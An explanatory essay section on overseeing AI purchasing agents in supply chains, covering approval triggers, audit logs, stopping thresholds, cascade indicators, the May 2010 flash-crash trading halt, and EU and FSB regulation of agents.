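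A buyer has to approve an irreversible order before the agent places it, since detecting a mistake later can't recover the loss. Ordinary software should be able to apply the rule that triggers this approval, such as "hold any order that would cost more than $500 to cancel". A rule like "ask a buyer about important orders" leaves the agent to judge which orders are important. The company should also estimate how often the rule will trigger, to check that buyers will have time to read each request.

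For each action, the company should record what information the agent used, where it came from, which version of the model was running and who approved the result. Without these records, nobody could trace a wrong order back to the drawing that caused it or fill in the spread matrix. The version matters because earlier tests may no longer apply after an update. An agent that gets a new model or tool should therefore return to rehearsal, at least briefly.

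To do that, the company must know when the model changes. Reed and colleagues describe a rule that requires British financial firms to ensure that suppliers of outsourced work disclose any development that could materially affect their service. The pump maker could ask for the same term in its contract, though Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist promises about agents whose behaviour they can't predict.

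A fallback also needs testing. Once a quarter, the company could switch off the agents for a day without warning and see whether its buyers can place the urgent orders. If they can place only 30 of the usual 55, it is better to find out on a quiet day than during a port closure. A second AI model is a less dependable fallback than it seems, because AI services can fail at the same time. Three of the best-known ones went down on the same morning in September.

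### Deciding in advance when to stop

It is easier to agree before deployment on how many errors would be too many, who can switch off the agents, and what must happen before they restart. Managers who have already spent a year introducing agents can usually find a reason to excuse a month of poor results.

Suppose the agent normally gets 12 of its 1,200 monthly orders wrong, and the company stops it after any month with 20 or more wrong orders. If errors are independent, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 2% of months, or once every four years. If the true error rate doubled, the company would have an 82% chance of stopping the agent in the first month. A threshold of 15 would raise that chance to 98%, but it would also stop an agent whose error rate hadn't changed nearly three times a year. The company can choose between the two thresholds by comparing the cost of an unnecessary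 stop with the cost of a month of extra errors.

Some events should stop the agent immediately, such as a payment above its limit or an irreversible order that no buyer approved. These events mean a safeguard has failed, even if the order turns out to be correct.

Error counts alone would miss much of a cascade, so the company, or a trade body with data from many firms, should also watch the following indicators.

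| Indicator | Kind of cascade | Warning or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of orders divided by variance of customer demand | Failure | The ratio rises as more firms in the chain use agents |
| Firms with the same error on the same day | Failure, usually from a common cause | More coincidences than separate errors would produce |
| Time from a fault to its correction | Failure | The slowest tenth of corrections take longer |
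| Share of orders that pass from agent to agent without approval | Both | A rise opens new routes for faults, and may show that deployment is spreading |
| Waiting time at furnaces, machine shops and certification | Deployment | A rise shows that faster ordering isn't producing faster output |
| Suppliers that deploy after their customers do | Deployment | More than among suppliers whose customers have no agents |

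The threshold for simultaneous errors depends on the number of firms. If 20 firms' agents each fail independently on 1% of working days, at least two will fail together on about four days a year, but three or more will do so only about once in four years. An alarm set at three failures would therefore be reasonable, because one set at two would mostly be set off by coincidences.

No single indicator is enough. Order variance may rise because a foundry has started requiring larger batches, and waiting times may rise because business is good. It would be much harder to find an ordinary explanation if order variance, correction times and agent-to-agent trade all rose at once.

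### The five-second halt of May 2010

Stopping the agents may not stop the damage. The best-known example of a halt that seems to have worked is from financial markets, during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, one firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, resold them and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The crash didn't require any software to malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active of these traders kept to the same trading pattern as prices fell.

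At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Staff of the two American market regulators, who investigated the event, wrote that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). Their findings are among the documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

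CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports its account. The pause didn't remove the original cause, a selling program that continued until 2:51, when prices were already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But it seems to have interrupted the loop and let buyers return.

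A similar halt would be much harder to arrange for pumps, because no one can stop every pump maker from ordering castings the way one exchange could stop all trading in the contract. A five-second pause also does no harm to a futures contract, whereas trucks would already be on the road and a casting would be scrap if pouring stopped partway.

The halt would have to last longer too. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, but a foundry manager may need two days to notice a strange set of orders, phone the customers and change the furnace schedule. With three weeks of seals in stock, the pump maker can stop ordering for a few days, but a month-long halt would itself cause a shortage. After a week's halt, about 300 small orders will be waiting. If the agents send them all on the first morning, suppliers will see a surge in demand, and the halt will have started a bullwhip. The company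 should release the waiting orders over several days and tell suppliers that they are delayed orders rather than new demand.

An advantage of physical trade is that orders can be cancelled cheaply during the two weeks before the foundry pours metal. If somebody halts new orders within those two weeks and then checks the ones already placed, that could prevent most of the damage.

### Who could demand the evidence

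As of late 2026, the main rules and guidance give regulators some ways to ask for evidence about agents, but mostly about one model or one company at a time.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test the models, and to give information to companies that adapt them. If a model poses systemic risks, the developer must also evaluate and mitigate those risks, guard against misuse, monitor the model and report serious incidents. As Reed and colleagues describe them, these duties don't specifically require a developer to test what happens when thousands of firms' agents trade with one another, though its assessment could cover this. Reed and colleagues also point out that a developer can't foresee how a risk will differ between two banks using the same model in different cities.

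The Act also requires companies that use AI systems classed as high-risk to monitor them, keep logs and suspend them if risks emerge. This is close to a legal stopping rule, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that buys castings. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

Financial regulators have gone further on agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created to monitor cross-border risks, published final guidance for financial firms on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in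 unexpected ways. The guidance also includes testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to the importance and risk of each use, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The report quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) warns that autonomous agents could disrupt connected systems and that their behaviour can change when they gain new tools or prompts.

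A bank could follow this advice well and still know little about other banks' agents. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, came closer to addressing this problem in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", which describes a common-cause failure (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). His main concern was cyber attacks, but much of the same preparation could help a bank handle a bad model update.

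National guidance on agents is less demanding. The 2025 Australian guidance by Reid and colleagues gives companies a toolkit rather than requirements, and covers only agents under one owner. In Britain, Reed and colleagues found that the data protection regulator's AI guidance predates generative AI, and that the regulators they studied were still researching or consulting on autonomous AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for finance by the end of 2026. The British government can also designate a critical supplier to the financial system, which must then take part in scenario tests and incident exercises, but these financial-sector measures don't cover a foundry or a pump maker.

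Besides objecting to supervision after the event, Reed and colleagues identify two gaps that a better-written rule for companies wouldn't close. The first is that responsibility falls mostly on the company using the AI, although its supplier may know more about the model's weaknesses and have more control over them. The second is that the tools for protecting the financial system as a whole were designed for human failures, not for failures that emerge when agents interact. Their argument for extending regulation to AI suppliers is more notable because Microsoft funded the work.

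They also describe an incentive to monitor agents less, which could undermine the staged approach. A company that monitors its agents closely produces evidence of breaches that it could otherwise plausibly claim not to have known about. The pump maker's careful records could therefore be used against it. A regulator could weaken this incentive by promising lighter treatment for faults that a company finds and reports during an approved trial. Britain's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach.

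Where regulation relies on a general standard such as reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would. This test is workable for a single order, but it wouldn't detect a weakness that many firms' agents share. Regulators could find such a weakness only with evidence from many companies at once.

### The cost of waiting and the problem of scale

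Tests also delay any good the agents would do. According to the FSB report quoted by PYMNTS, financial firms should consider the risks of not adopting AI, including weaker competitiveness and less ability to detect cyber threats. If the pump maker's agents already make fewer errors than its buyers, waiting may mean more mistakes as well as higher costs.

A rough calculation can help a company decide how much delay is worthwhile. Suppose waiting a year for the results of a regional trial costs the pump maker $540,000, the $45,000 a month it hoped to save on small orders. If a cascade would cost it $20 million, waiting is worthwhile if the results let it cut the chance of a cascade by at least 2.7 percentage points. If the cascade would also cost other firms $80 million, a reduction of 0.54 points would be enough for the industry as a whole. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore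 test too little. However, the delay costs the economy less than it costs the pump maker, since most of the saving would have come at suppliers' expense.

A staged release lets the company use agents for small, cancellable orders while it waits for evidence about large ones. The case for waiting is weakest where mistakes are easy to reverse, and there the company may learn more from the agents' everyday work than from another month of testing.

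The harder objection is that a small trial can miss effects that appear only at scale. Suppose faults spread only between agents, so that R, the average number of further faults each fault directly causes, is proportional to the share of firms with agents. If R is 0.4 at 25% and 0.8 at 50%, one fault leads to an average total of 1.7 faults at the lower share and 5 at the higher one, counting the first. At 75%, R would be 1.2 and faults could keep growing until people intervened, whereas a straight line through the two earlier totals would predict only about 8.

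This is a good reason to extrapolate R instead of the number of faults. A straight line through 0.4 and 0.8 gives 1.2, so the trial could have revealed the danger without reaching it. But R might not keep rising in a straight line, for example if the last firms to deploy have the most customers. The trial should therefore include some of the largest firms, and the release should slow down as the estimated R approaches 1.

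The relevant share is also the share of the whole market that uses agents, not the share of the trial's participants. If eight of a region's 32 casting buyers join and six of them use agents, the trial's records show 75%, but only 19% of the region's buyers have agents through the trial. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers offered a programme to 80% of the households they sampled but reached only 20% of the neighbourhood. The casting trial could easily report no spillover at 75% when the share of the whole market never came near that level.

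The models in a year-long trial may also be replaced before it ends. The old model's error rates are a poor guide to the new one's, but the trial will have measured things that change more slowly, such as how much the furnaces can produce, which buyers share a foundry and how long people take to cancel an order. When a new model arrives, the researchers could repeat the error tests in a few weeks and combine the results with what they already know about the foundries.
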